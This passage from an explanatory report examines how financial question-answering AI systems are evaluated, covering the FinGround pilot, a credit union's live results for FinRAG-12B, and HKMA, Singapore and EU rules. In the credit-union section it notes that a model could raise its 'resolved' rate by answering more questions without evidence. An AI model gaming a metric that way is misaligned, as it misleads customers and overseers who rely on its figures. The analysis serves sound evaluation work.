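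The pilot had no comparison group and no independent check of the answers, so it can't show how many errors FinGround missed or whether the analysts made fewer mistakes with it than without it. It can still reveal errors that go undetected and whether analysts are willing to use the tool. Twenty of the 24 analysts rated the tool at least 4 out of 5, and the group strongly preferred citations of a specific table cell to citations of a whole paragraph. Guo and colleagues call the figures qualitative signals and warn that analysts who come to trust the system may check less.

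A firm could get a better miss rate by having experts check a random sample of the answers that the system had passed.

### What a credit union measured

FinRAG-12B, the banking model trained to decline some questions, runs at more than 40 financial institutions, but Katerenchuk and colleagues published live-use results from only one, a large US credit union. They randomly sampled 3,297 customer questions from May to December 2025 and compared FinRAG-12B with the model it replaced. Both models used the same search and documents.

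| | Old model | FinRAG-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,044 | 2,253 |
| Resolved | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Unresolved | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Satisfied users | 59.5% | 62.9% |

The rise in resolved questions is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in satisfaction could easily be. Katerenchuk and colleagues don't explain what determined which model answered each question, so a change in what customers asked over the seven months could account for some of the difference.

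"Resolved" here means that the customer didn't need to be passed on to staff, whether or not the answer was correct. A customer who is told the wrong early repayment charge, and believes it, counts as resolved. A model could therefore improve its resolution rate by answering more questions without evidence. Katerenchuk and colleagues did not measure how many of the live answers were correct.

The results also can't show whether the laboratory scores predicted live performance. The laboratory test compared FinRAG-12B's answers with GPT-4.1's and the untrained Gemma model's, but the credit union compared them with the older model's. Testing the older model on the same 258 questions would have allowed at least one comparison between a laboratory gain and a gain in use.

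### What changes in real use

Customers write short, vague questions. Katerenchuk and colleagues found that real banking questions averaged 9.9 words, while those a model wrote in a single step averaged 19.6. When they had a model rewrite its questions to imitate customers, turning "What is the minimum credit score required for mortgage approval?" into "min credit score for mortgage", the average fell to 8.9 words. The rewritten questions were still less varied than the real ones, with 45% of their word pairs distinct, compared with 72%.

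Documents also change. A bank may change its savings rate every few weeks, so a correct answer in March will be marked wrong if the reference answer dates from January. The live system can also retrieve the January rate sheet in March and give the old rate. The Korean assessors flagged outdated documents among the errors, but a test on a fixed collection won't include them unless someone adds them. Document quality varies too. Of the 43 filings in the FinGround pilot, 15 had scanning faults or unusual formatting, and the reported miss rate was 5.2% on these and 3.1% on the rest.

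A follow-up question such as "And for joint accounts?" depends on the earlier conversation. Eleven of the Korean chatbot's 224 hallucinations were inconsistent with earlier parts of the conversation. *K-FinHallu* includes conversations, but each has only one planted error. In real use, a wrong answer at the second turn becomes part of the text the model uses to answer the third, so one mistake can lead to several.

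Most users don't report errors, either because they don't notice them or because reporting takes effort. The Korean assessors, whose job was to look for faults, flagged 42% of answers, while the analysts in the FinGround pilot reported missed errors equal to 1.5% of their questions. The systems and definitions differ, but counting complaints is a poor substitute for reading a sample of answers.

Satisfaction ratings have a similar gap. Based on the credit union's percentages, about 87% of the old model's ratings came from resolved questions, which made up only about 79% of the questions classed as resolved or unresolved. Customers whom the system failed were apparently less likely to leave a rating.

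### What supervisors expect

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, gives advice on testing in *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). The report draws on trials in which 10 banks tested 15 uses of generative AI, including customer chatbots. It suggests testing a chatbot with a simple question, such as what benefits a credit card offers, then a follow-up ("How can I apply for it?"), then a confused request, such as how to apply for another bank's card. It also recommends testing with typing errors, contradictions and attempts to mislead the model.

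For chatbots, the report gives three example measures:

- **Relevance accuracy:** the share of answers that agree with the facts in the bank's document collection.
- **Hallucination rate:** how often responses contain made-up or unverifiable information.
- **Latency:** the average response time.

An answer based on an outdated rate sheet would pass the first two measures because it agrees with the collection. The list also has no measure of completeness or refusal, so a chatbot that left out every early withdrawal penalty could still score well. The listed measures are examples, though, and a bank can add its own.

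HKMA also describes banks that used model graders, asked customers and staff for feedback, and sent uncertain cases to human reviewers. It advises banks to keep re-evaluating their systems after launch, which would help when documents change. In a covering circular, HKMA (2025) encouraged all the institutions it authorizes to review the report, but the report is guidance and does not require testing.

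Singapore has gone further in setting formal expectations. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on October 7, 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies. They take effect a year later, and firms can introduce them in phases. The authority's press release on the earlier draft, carried by Mondo Visione, lists evaluation and testing, monitoring and change management among the controls firms should have, in proportion to the risk. This leaves firms largely to decide for themselves what to measure and how many answers to check.

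Under the guidelines, firms are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank in Singapore would therefore be unwise to rely on a vendor's benchmark score, or on a resolution rate from another firm's customers, without testing the system on its own documents.

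Guo and colleagues present FinGround as a way to meet the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which they expected to apply from August 2026, the date in the law when they published their study that April. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, extended the deadlines. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

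The later date may not matter for most question answering over company filings. Annex III covers financial uses such as assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, so a tool that helps an analyst read a 10-K would probably fall outside it.
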